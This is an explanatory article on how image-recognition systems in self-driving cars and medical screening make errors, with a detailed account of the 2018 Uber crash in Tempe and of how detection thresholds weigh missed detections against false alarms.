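# Machine-vision errors in self-driving cars and medicine: why they are dangerous and why their causes are hard to find

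## How image-recognition systems work and what makes them opaque

Image-recognition software works out what a picture shows. A *classifier* assigns an image, or an object in it, to one of a set of categories and gives each category a score. For a chest X-ray, the scores might be 0.83 for "pneumonia" and 0.17 for "no pneumonia". A *detector* also locates objects, returning a list of boxes for each camera frame, each with a category such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a score. Hospitals use classifiers to help read scans, and self-driving cars use detectors to find the people and vehicles around them. Most of these programs are now neural networks, large mathematical functions whose numerical settings come from training on examples. Their mistakes have played a part in fatal crashes, including the one in which an Uber test car struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

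### One camera frame, from pixels to boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector whose stages are distinct enough to follow one at a time. The detector is old for this field, but *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it as a leading choice for driving and medical imaging.

A colour frame 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high reaches the software as 1.8 million numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. No single number shows whether the frame contains a person. The frame first goes through a stack of convolutional layers (13 in the larger network that Ren and colleagues used). Each layer slides small grids of weights across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to bigger arrangements such as a wheel or the outline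 of a head. Engineers call these responses *features*. The stack outputs a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 cells, with a long list of feature values in each cell.

The detector then tries nine preset boxes at every cell, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 candidates for the frame. The network gives each candidate a score for containing any object, plus four numbers that shift and resize the box to fit better. Many candidates overlap, so the software prunes them. It measures overlap as *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and where this exceeds 0.7 it keeps only the higher-scoring box. About 2,000 remain, and at most the 300 with the highest scores go to another part of the network, which scores each one for every category and adjusts the box again.

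*MetaDetect* (2020) describes the last steps, which are common to most detectors. The highest-scoring category becomes the label, and the software discards every box whose score falls below a chosen *threshold*. A remaining detection might read "pedestrian, 0.71", with the corners of its box. *Online 3D Multi-Camera Perception through Robust 2D Tracking and Depth-based Late Aggregation* (2025) describes a shift to newer designs, which often predict locations directly instead of using preset boxes. These designs still output boxes, labels and scores.

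An engineer usually picks the threshold. If it is 0.5, the detector drops a pedestrian who scores 0.48 from its list. Later stages then receive the same output as they would for an empty road, and unless the logs keep the raw scores, nobody can tell afterwards that the detector came close to reporting the pedestrian.

### What happens to the output

A box around an object in a single frame doesn't show how fast the object is moving, so a driving system links detections over time, which engineers call *tracking*. *Beyond the Survey* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the software compares each new detection with existing tracks, by overlap or by appearance, and pairs up the best matches. An unmatched detection can start a new track, and a track ends if it goes unmatched for long enough. The system estimates speed and direction from each track. A prediction stage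 then extends that motion a few seconds ahead, a planning stage picks a path for the car, and a control stage turns the path into steering and braking.

Mistakes at the start of this chain are hard to correct later. When Ma and colleagues varied the detector and the tracking method separately, better detectors improved tracking by more than 10%, while better linking of detections across frames improved it by less than 5%. When they took correct boxes, deleted about one in five at random, jittered the rest and added false ones across the frame, most trackers' scores fell sharply. Confidence thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 gave the best overall balance on their footage of dancers, and higher ones led to more missed detections. Their videos show crowds, dancers and athletes, so the percentages don't transfer to a car with radar and laser sensors, but tracking should still depend on detection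 there.

Delays in detection also increase the distance a car needs to stop. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) calculated that a pedestrian must be at least 22 metres away for automatic emergency braking to succeed at 30 km/h. The car needs 12 metres to brake on a slippery surface and travels 4 metres during 0.4 seconds of processing. The other 6 metres allow for the front of the car and a safety margin. Each further 0.4 seconds without a usable detection adds more than 3 metres to the total.

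In a clinic, the score usually goes to a person or into a queue. The software may *flag* scans above a threshold for a radiologist, *rank* the day's scans so that the highest scores come first, or *dismiss* scans below some low threshold so that no radiologist reads them. The harm from a wrong score depends on how the software uses it. If a scan showing a tumour scores low, a radiologist working with flags still sees it, though perhaps with too little suspicion. If the software ranks scans, the radiologist reads it later, and if the software dismisses it, no radiologist reads it.

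### Counting the errors

For any one category, four outcomes are possible.

| | The system reports it | The system does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **It is there** | True positive (TP) | Missed detection, or false negative (FN) |
| **It is not there** | False alarm, or false positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from the counts in the cells:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real cases that the system reports.
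- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of clear cases that it correctly leaves alone.
- Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus sensitivity.

Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 scans through a classifier and 50 of them show a tumour. The classifier flags 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 healthy scans. Its sensitivity is 90%, its miss rate 10% and its specificity 90%, but about two in three of the flagged scans (95 of 140) are healthy because healthy scans far outnumber those with tumours. Lowering the threshold for flagging a scan would catch some of the five missed tumours but cause more false alarms, while raising it would reduce false alarms but miss more tumours.

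*Misclassification* means that the system detects something but gives it the wrong category. The table for each category has no separate cell for this error. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a bicycle, the error counts as a missed detection in the pedestrian table and a false alarm in the bicycle table. Someone who sees only the pedestrian table would wrongly conclude that the system detected nothing. The difference may matter a great deal, since a car can brake for a bicycle too.

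Testers of pedestrian detectors have to decide when a reported box counts as having found a person. Feifel and colleagues require an overlap above 0.5 with the box that a human annotator drew, so a badly placed box on a real pedestrian can count as both a miss and a false alarm. Specificity is close to meaningless for these detectors because a street scene has no definite number of places without a pedestrian. If testers counted all 20,000 candidate boxes, nearly every detector would score close to 100%. They therefore report the miss rate together with the number of false positives per image.

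### How training sets the weights

Engineers collect images, and human annotators draw boxes and attach labels. An algorithm then adjusts the network until its outputs agree with the labels, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes this *supervised learning* as a search. The architecture fixes a family of possible functions, one for each setting of the weights, and training looks for the function whose predictions deviate least from the labels.

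The first half of Faster R-CNN, which proposes the boxes, illustrates the search. Ren and colleagues started its new layers with small random weights and took the shared layers from a network that others had trained to classify photographs. In each training image, they automatically labelled a candidate box "object" if it overlapped an annotator's box by more than 0.7 and "background" if it overlapped every such box by less than 0.3. The network assigns each candidate a probability *p* of being an object, and the *loss* measures how wrong that probability is. For an object, the loss is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. For background, it is −log(1 − *p*). A second term in the loss penalises boxes in the wrong place.

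Calculus then gives, for every weight *w*, the slope of the loss *L* with respect to that weight, and the algorithm moves the weight a little way downhill:

new *w* = *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *η* is the step size, which Ren and colleagues set at 0.001 and later cut to 0.0001. They also used two standard refinements that smooth the steps and keep the weights small. They repeated the update 80,000 times, each time on 256 candidates from one image. This process set every weight in the network, including about 2.4 million in the box-proposing layers alone. After training, engineers test the network on images that were not used to train it.

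What a network responds to depends heavily on its training examples. Ma and colleagues found that a newer detector, with weights from a general collection of photographs, detected far fewer people in their street videos than an older one that its makers had trained further on similar footage. Such a mismatch between the training data and the data in use is called a *distribution shift*. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* that this kind of fault may become apparent only when a car meets a situation missing from its training.

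### What "opaque" means

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read all its weights and could, with enough patience, follow the arithmetic from the first pixel to the final score. A model is *opaque* when a person can inspect every calculation in it and still not find a reason they can follow. A weight of −0.0131, for example, might multiply one intermediate number, and the product is then added to thousands of others. No step in this process amounts to "two legs, upright, therefore a pedestrian". *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) explains this in terms of surveyability, meaning that people can inspect the weights but nobody can comprehend them all. The training procedure, by contrast, is well understood, and students on a first course often program it themselves.

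Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of opacity. *Prediction opacity* means not knowing which real-world patterns the trained function encodes. *Learning opacity* means not knowing why the weights developed as they did, and it persists even for designers who have recorded every step. Stein and Raidl argue that some learning opacity may be irreducible, because training is sensitive to the random starting weights, feeds back on itself and depends on the data throughout, much like weather and other complex systems. This argument is about training, so it leaves open whether researchers can find out what a finished network relies on. They try to do so with tools such as heatmaps that mark the influential parts of an image.

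Here, "opaque" refers only to complexity, not to secrecy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises two widely used accounts that cover both. Jenna Burrell lists scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy as sources of opacity, while Cynthia Rudin distinguishes models too complex for anyone to follow from models that their owners keep private. If a carmaker kept a ten-line braking rule as a trade secret, a court order could reveal it and people could easily understand it. A detector can be opaque even if anyone may download its weights. A maker can confuse secrecy with complexity by saying that a network cannot be explained when asked for its test results. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), useful disclosures are often feasible even for algorithms that nobody can explain. It also argues that opacity is partly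 the developer's choice, since simpler models often perform nearly as well. However, the studies it cites for this concern fraud detection and public policy, and interpreting camera pixels may well be harder.

An image-recognition network can be opaque even though its output is repeatable. Chance enters during training, through the starting weights and the sampling of examples, so two training runs can produce different networks. Once training stops, the weights of an ordinary detector stay fixed, and the same pixels give the same scores apart from tiny rounding differences. Investigators can therefore run a recorded frame through the software again and expect the same mistake, but this won't tell them why it happens.

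### Three questions about one error

Suppose a self-driving car hits a man carrying a surfboard across the road. The logs may show *what the system perceived*: a box around the man, the label "pedestrian", a score of 0.41 against a threshold of 0.5, and no track. Because the network is opaque, they don't show *why it perceived that*. Perhaps the training images contained nobody with a surfboard, or perhaps the network had come to rely on a shortcut, a cue such as a visible pair of arms that happened to go with the label in training. To find *what allowed the error to cause harm*, an investigator looks at who set the threshold at 0.5, whether a second sensor could have triggered the brakes, how fast the car was going and whether anyone was supervising it.

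Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, though people often assume it does. A company can learn exactly what its software perceived without knowing why. It can also prevent the next injury, by slowing the car or adding an independent brake, without finding out why the network failed. And a good explanation of the network's behaviour would not cover the company's own choices.

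### What different driving systems leave to read

How much an investigator can learn about what the system perceived depends on how its engineers built it. In a *modular system*, perception, prediction and planning are separate stages that pass readable outputs along, such as the bounding boxes and trajectories described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). If the perception output included the pedestrian with the right position and speed, the fault lies in a later stage. If not, it lies in perception. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) counts this traceability as a benefit, but also notes that a box and a label leave out the surrounding scene, including things that might have helped the planner. The perception stage is also usually a neural network itself, so the log shows that it missed the pedestrian but not why.

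An *end-to-end system* uses one trained network to go from sensor data to a driving path or command. It need not produce a list of objects at any stage, and when it doesn't, engineers have no ready way to tell even what it perceived. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) names the loss of interpretability as a significant drawback that affects debugging, verification and safety guarantees. Engineers correct such systems through rounds of new data and retraining "guided mainly by best guesses", according to *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026). Carmakers accept this because hand-written driving rules also have limits. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design after finding human values hard to codify, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth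 Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, warned that its competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems brings risks.

The two designs have been becoming more alike. Understanding AI cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps camera data directly to a planned path and also outputs the objects it has found. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, described a design in which an encoder turns camera, laser and radar data into objects and *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that no person can read, while a decoder produces predictions and driving actions. The list of objects from such a system is useful evidence, but it needs careful interpretation. If the driving decision also drew on the embeddings, a pedestrian on the list could have had little effect on the path, and one missing from the list could still have influenced it.

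## How a wrong label led to a death: the 2018 Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, had been driving itself for 19 minutes along a route Uber had mapped in advance. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lights, but there was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed.

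The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its investigators built a timeline from the car's logs and published it in the *Vehicle Automation Report* and the final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber supplied the logs and a playback of the sensor data, and one of its executives belonged to the group that studied the automation. The investigators could check the car's speed against Volvo's own recorders, which agreed with Uber's data, but they had only Uber's data for the labels that the software gave Herzberg.

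### What the car recorded

Uber's system combined cameras, radar and *lidar*, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. Cameras contributed to this classification, but every label in the timeline came from radar or lidar, and Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact. The error was therefore one of machine perception in general, not only of interpreting camera images.

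| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
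| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other, or "unknown" (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

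Investigators took some time to establish this sequence. Two months after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported the first official version, in which the system classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* had warned that its information would be supplemented or corrected, and the later timeline added the radar's first label and the repeated switching between labels. In the text of the later automation report, the NTSB wrote that the system first classified Herzberg as "other", but the table in the same report begins with "vehicle". The text may refer to the first lidar label, which came 0.4 seconds after the radar's.

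### How the labels hid her movement

Uber's software used an object's label to help predict where the object would go. Each kind of object had a typical *goal*, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, the record of where it had been, to predict a path.

When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software usually went back to predicting that the object would stay still. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as standing still, and did not count them as obstacles unless they were already directly in the car's path.

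Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's path. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's final report, and assuming the car was in the middle of its lane, she moved about 9 metres across the road in the 5.6 seconds after the radar first detected her. Her speed was therefore about 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. Two positions taken a second apart should have been enough to show which way she was going, however the software classified her.

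Safety engineers noticed this problem as soon as the details reached the press. Peter Ladkin pointed out on a mailing list for system-safety specialists that, because the software started afresh at each relabelling, it could have no rule for braking when an object of any kind was on a collision course. He thought a decent hazard analysis, in which engineers list in advance how a design could cause harm, would have caught this. Driscoll (2019) replied in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, asking why a car needs to classify obstacles beyond separating things it must not hit from things it safely can, such as plastic bags and blown snow. Labels do help a car predict movement, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. But Driscoll's question is a good one for this crash, because the software had an object in roughly the right place for more than five seconds but discarded its past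 movement each time it changed the label.

The discarded history can't be the whole explanation, though. At 2.5 seconds the software labelled Herzberg a bicycle for the second time in a row, and the timeline shows no further change until 1.5 seconds. During that second it had both a stable label and a tracking history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The most likely reason is that the label came with a goal, which for a bicycle in a lane was to follow the lane. This is an inference, because the NTSB cautions that path prediction involved many factors that its table leaves out. If it is right, keeping the history through each relabelling might not have been enough, because the software could still have given too much weight to what bicycles usually do.

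At 1.5 seconds the label returned to "other" and the prediction to "static". Herzberg was now partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to pass to the right of her. She was walking from left to right, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

### The last 1.2 seconds

At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where the car had to slow at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or its braking had to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, which gave it time to check that the hazard was real, or gave the operator time to take over. Uber called this step *action suppression*. It told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no danger.

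The operator received no warning when the one-second suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* described the system as alerting her during the suppression, but in its final report the NTSB placed the alarm at the end, 0.2 seconds before impact. After the suppression, the car would brake up to Uber's limits if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the car would sound the alarm and begin to slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

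How much could braking have done at that point? The logged speeds give a reasonable estimate. The car fell from 43.2 mph to 39.0 mph over the last 1.2 seconds, mostly because it was already slowing for a right turn ahead, and it covered about 22.3 metres. In metric units its speed at the start was 19.3 metres per second. To stop in that distance it would have needed a steady deceleration of

*v*² / 2*d* = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

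This is above Uber's limit of 7 m/s², which agrees with the NTSB's statement that preventing the collision required more than the design allowed. Braking at 7 m/s² from the first instant would have left a speed of

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 mph

at the place where the car hit her. An impact at that speed carries about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph.

However, Uber's software could not apply 7 m/s² immediately. If braking builds from zero at 5 m/s³, the car loses 2.5*t*² metres per second in *t* seconds. It would have reached Herzberg after about 1.24 seconds, before the brakes were at full strength, and would have slowed by only 3.8 metres per second. The table compares this with other assumptions, all for braking that starts at 1.2 seconds with no mechanical delay.

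| Braking | Speed on reaching the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Builds from zero at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit) | About 35 mph |
| The same, added to the slowing already under way | About 30 mph |
| Builds from zero at 20 m/s³ (Uber's limit after the crash), up to 7 m/s² | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| 0.92 *g* at once (the most that police found the car could manage on that road) | Stops after about 21 metres |

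These figures are for a fixed point of impact. Braking at a steady 7 m/s² would also have delayed the car by almost half a second, and Herzberg would have been about 0.7 metres further across the road by then.

The combination of Uber's braking rules made the car nearly useless in an emergency. Removing only the one-second wait, which has attracted much of the criticism, would have changed little, because the software would still have treated the collision as unavoidable and would not have braked hard. Even if Uber had also allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash, the 5 m/s³ limit would have kept the impact at 30 mph or more.

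By the same calculation, the car would have stopped short of Herzberg within Uber's own braking limits if it had started braking at least about 2.2 seconds before impact, when she was some 42 metres away. At that moment, the software had been classifying her as a bicycle for 0.4 seconds and predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted braking system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and brake for them. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two companies' systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritise conflicting brake commands. Ladkin defended running only one system as a general approach, since analysing every interaction between two can be an enormous task, but he said there would surely be situations that the disabled system would have handled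 better.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with City Safety on. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because braking gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran this test on its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably optimistic. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, provided some independent support by driving the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

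### Why the label was never "pedestrian"

The log records what the system detected in unusual detail, but not why the software chose those labels. The published timeline omits the scores for the rejected labels, so it is impossible to tell whether "pedestrian" was ever close to being chosen. The NTSB also didn't report any examination of the classifier's training data or of what the classifier relied on.

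At one point the NTSB wrote that the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly because she crossed at "a location without a crosswalk" and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Read literally, this means her position on the map prevented the right label, and several publications read it that way. According to IEEE Spectrum, the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, went further and described closeness to a crosswalk as a feature the model used to classify people.

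Other passages in the final report are hard to reconcile with this. In its description of path prediction, the NTSB wrote that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but might still predict a crossing from their observed speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. That rule would make no sense if the software could not label anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. The NTSB drew the same distinction later in its analysis, where it wrote that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assume that they meant to jaywalk. It attributed the missing label there to the general difficulty of identifying objects, which hardly explains the error.

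The sentence about the crosswalk most plausibly conflates two failures. The absence of a crosswalk explains why the software would not have assigned a person the goal of crossing the road, but it probably doesn't explain why the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle. The documents do not list everything that went into a label, so the map may still have influenced the classifier. Uber could have tested this by replaying the sensor data with a crosswalk added to the map, but neither NTSB report mentions such an experiment.

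The mislabeling may have had other causes. Herzberg was walking beside a bicycle, and a lidar return from the two together may not have looked like a typical pedestrian or a typical cyclist. Uber's training data may also have contained few people pushing bicycles. Both explanations are guesses. The label "bicycle" was partly correct, but it did harm because of what the software assumed about where bicycles go.

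### Uber's repairs and its replay

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the software in several ways:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- It could give a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.
- It no longer suppressed braking for a second, and it braked in an emergency even if that could only soften the impact.
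- Braking could build up four times as fast, at 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority.

Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression, but this was at speeds of up to 25 mph, and the Tempe car had been travelling at almost 45 mph.

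Uber tested the changes by running the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The company reported that this version correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The NTSB added in its final report that this would have prevented the crash.

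Uber ran the replay itself, on a crash whose outcome it knew, and the NTSB documents do not describe an independent repetition. Braking that early would clearly have been enough, since about 2.2 seconds would have sufficed. The correct label is harder to explain, because the listed repairs concern what happens after labelling and would not obviously make a classifier better at recognising a woman with a bicycle. The automation report mentions that the September version included "other changes", without naming them. The public record therefore does not explain why the older software mislabelled her, although Uber could show that the newer version got this case right.

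### The official cause and the classifier

The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of a crash but does not assign legal blame. For Tempe, it named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and too little protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also found that two other factors contributed: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

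There is strong evidence that the operator was distracted. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no such activity. A police officer who drove the same car along the road four nights later could see a colleague in dark clothes, standing with a bicycle, from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

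Many press accounts emphasized the software's role. Streetsblog SF (2019) attributed the death to flaws in Uber's software, and stressed the changing labels and the missing provision for jaywalkers. In *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, which drew on the preliminary findings, the commentator Brad Templeton had already identified the main problem as a failure of Uber's perception system.

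If the software had consistently labeled Herzberg a pedestrian from the start, it might well have predicted her path in time, even under the old rules. But the wrong label was not enough to cause her death by itself. Software that kept her earlier positions and accounted for her sideways movement could have braked even while labeling her a "bicycle" or an "unknown object". Volvo's automatic emergency braking might have prevented the crash without any change to Uber's classifier. A second person in the car might have prevented it too, but Uber had gone from two people per car to one about five months earlier.

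Uber also had good reason to expect the error. Its cars were experimental, and the NTSB wrote that failures in such systems are normal and that developers must plan for them. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and its training course included motorised dummies to prepare them for this. Yet Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside crosswalks.

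It is difficult to treat the operator as a separate cause from the company, because Uber's main protection in an emergency was a person who would notice it and take over. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that humans are very poor at watching automation for rare failures, and the operator had already completed the same route 73 times. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom looked at the recordings. Its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 people breaking the phone rule, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator. At the time of the crash, Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

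Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested self-driving cars with a person inside, and IEEE Spectrum reported that the state's oversight committee for these vehicles had met only twice.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the official finding but added his own statement. He called the crash predictable except for its exact time and place, and applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber's managers as well as the operator, because the managers had removed the second person from the car when testing seemed to be going well. His account fits the evidence better than blaming the classifier alone or ranking the operator's phone first and the company second. The operator's inattention was the last failure and was inexcusable, but Uber had built a system in which a wrong label and a few seconds of inattention could kill someone.

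## Deciding which errors matter most

Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because it feared false alarms, even though the car would then respond later to a real hazard. Every company that builds a detector makes a similar trade-off when it sets a threshold. Engineers have to weigh how much harm each kind of error does as well as how often it happens, because missing one pedestrian can do more harm than hundreds of needless stops.

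### When to act on an uncertain detection

Suppose a detector reports a possible pedestrian ahead, and the probability that someone is really there is *p*. If the car brakes for nobody, the cost is *C*_false. If it carries on and someone is there, the cost is *C*_miss. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss. Braking is the better choice when

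*p* × *C*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *C*_false

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

The threshold for braking depends only on how harmful one error is relative to the other. Setting it doesn't require putting a price on a life, but someone has to judge how many needless stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian. If the answer is 1,000, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, even if the road is almost certainly clear.

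| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a braking threshold how a company weighs the two errors. A company whose cars brake only above 50% is acting as if hitting a pedestrian were no worse than stopping for nothing. But this criticism holds only if the scores are true probabilities, and a detector's raw scores often aren't. Of the objects that score 50%, 90% might be real, or only 20%. Engineers can check how well scores match outcomes, which they call *calibration*, but this is hard for scores near 0.1%, where only about one detection in 1,000 is real.

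Even if its probability estimates were perfect, a car that followed the 0.1% rule would be very unpleasant to ride in. For detections at exactly that probability, it would brake needlessly 999 times for every real pedestrian. Shadows, signs and drifting steam are much more common than people in the car's path. If the software produced one false candidate just above the threshold each minute, the car would brake needlessly 60 times an hour.

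Some of those stops would also cause crashes because the driver behind failed to react in time. Suppose one needless stop in 100 leads to a rear-end crash, and such a crash is a tenth as bad as hitting a pedestrian. On the scale where the harm of a needless stop is 1 and that of a miss is 1,000, these crashes raise the average harm of a needless stop to 2. The threshold doubles, but only to 0.2%. It could rise much further if owners come to distrust automatic braking after false alarms and switch it off, because the harm of a false alarm would then include the pedestrian deaths and injuries the system would have prevented later.

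Makers can also avoid some of this trade-off. A car that detects something doubtful 80 metres ahead can wait a tenth of a second for another frame, travelling about 2 metres in that time at 45 mph. At 20 metres it can't wait as long. The car can also ease off the accelerator at a low probability and save hard braking for a higher one, since slowing gently does little harm if nobody is there. The rule still applies, but the consequences of a mistake differ for each response, so each needs its own threshold.

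It is unclear how often driverless cars cause rear-end crashes by braking for nothing. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, lists 88 rear-end crashes with a reported injury up to June 2026. These make up about half of all its injury crashes, but are 48% fewer than the company would expect from human drivers over the same distance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal crash reports from all US operators with a national sample of police reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle.

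Abrupt braking might explain some of this imbalance. Jang saw no sign of it, because driverless cars were stationary less often than human-driven ones when hit from behind (52% against 65%). But this is a weak test, since a car hit during hard braking may well still be moving.

### A screening example

Screening programmes, which test mostly healthy people, face the same choice. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan, 6 of them have cancer, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

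| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer** | 5.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| **No cancer** | 49.7 | 944.3 | 994 |

On average the classifier finds about 5 cancers, misses fewer than 1 and raises about 50 false alarms. Only about one flagged person in ten has cancer. False alarms outnumber missed cancers by 83 to 1, but the misses do more harm in total if a missed cancer is more than 83 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who only counted errors would still put all the effort into reducing false alarms.

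The same arithmetic can be used to judge a proposal to lower the threshold. Suppose the lower threshold would raise sensitivity to 95% and reduce specificity to 90%. The programme would find 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 people and raise about 50 more false alarms, or 166 for each extra cancer. The change is worthwhile only if finding that cancer matters more than sparing 166 people a false alarm.

Six cancers per 1,000 is realistic for breast screening. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI support for reading mammograms, radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The example's false-alarm rate is higher than the trial's interim rate, which *Augmentation or erosion?* gives as 1.5% in both groups, or about 15 women per 1,000. But the trial's rate is for the whole screening process, in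 which radiologists can dismiss a doubtful mark from the software before anyone calls the patient back.

### What each error costs a patient

After a false alarm, a patient gets a letter or a phone call, returns for more images and sometimes has a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety, uncertainty and unnecessary invasive procedures among the harms to patients. For most people this ends when the further tests find no cancer.

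A missed cancer can keep growing until it causes symptoms or until the next screening. Doctors call a cancer found between a normal screening result and the next appointment an *interval cancer*. These are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which is why screening programmes count them carefully.

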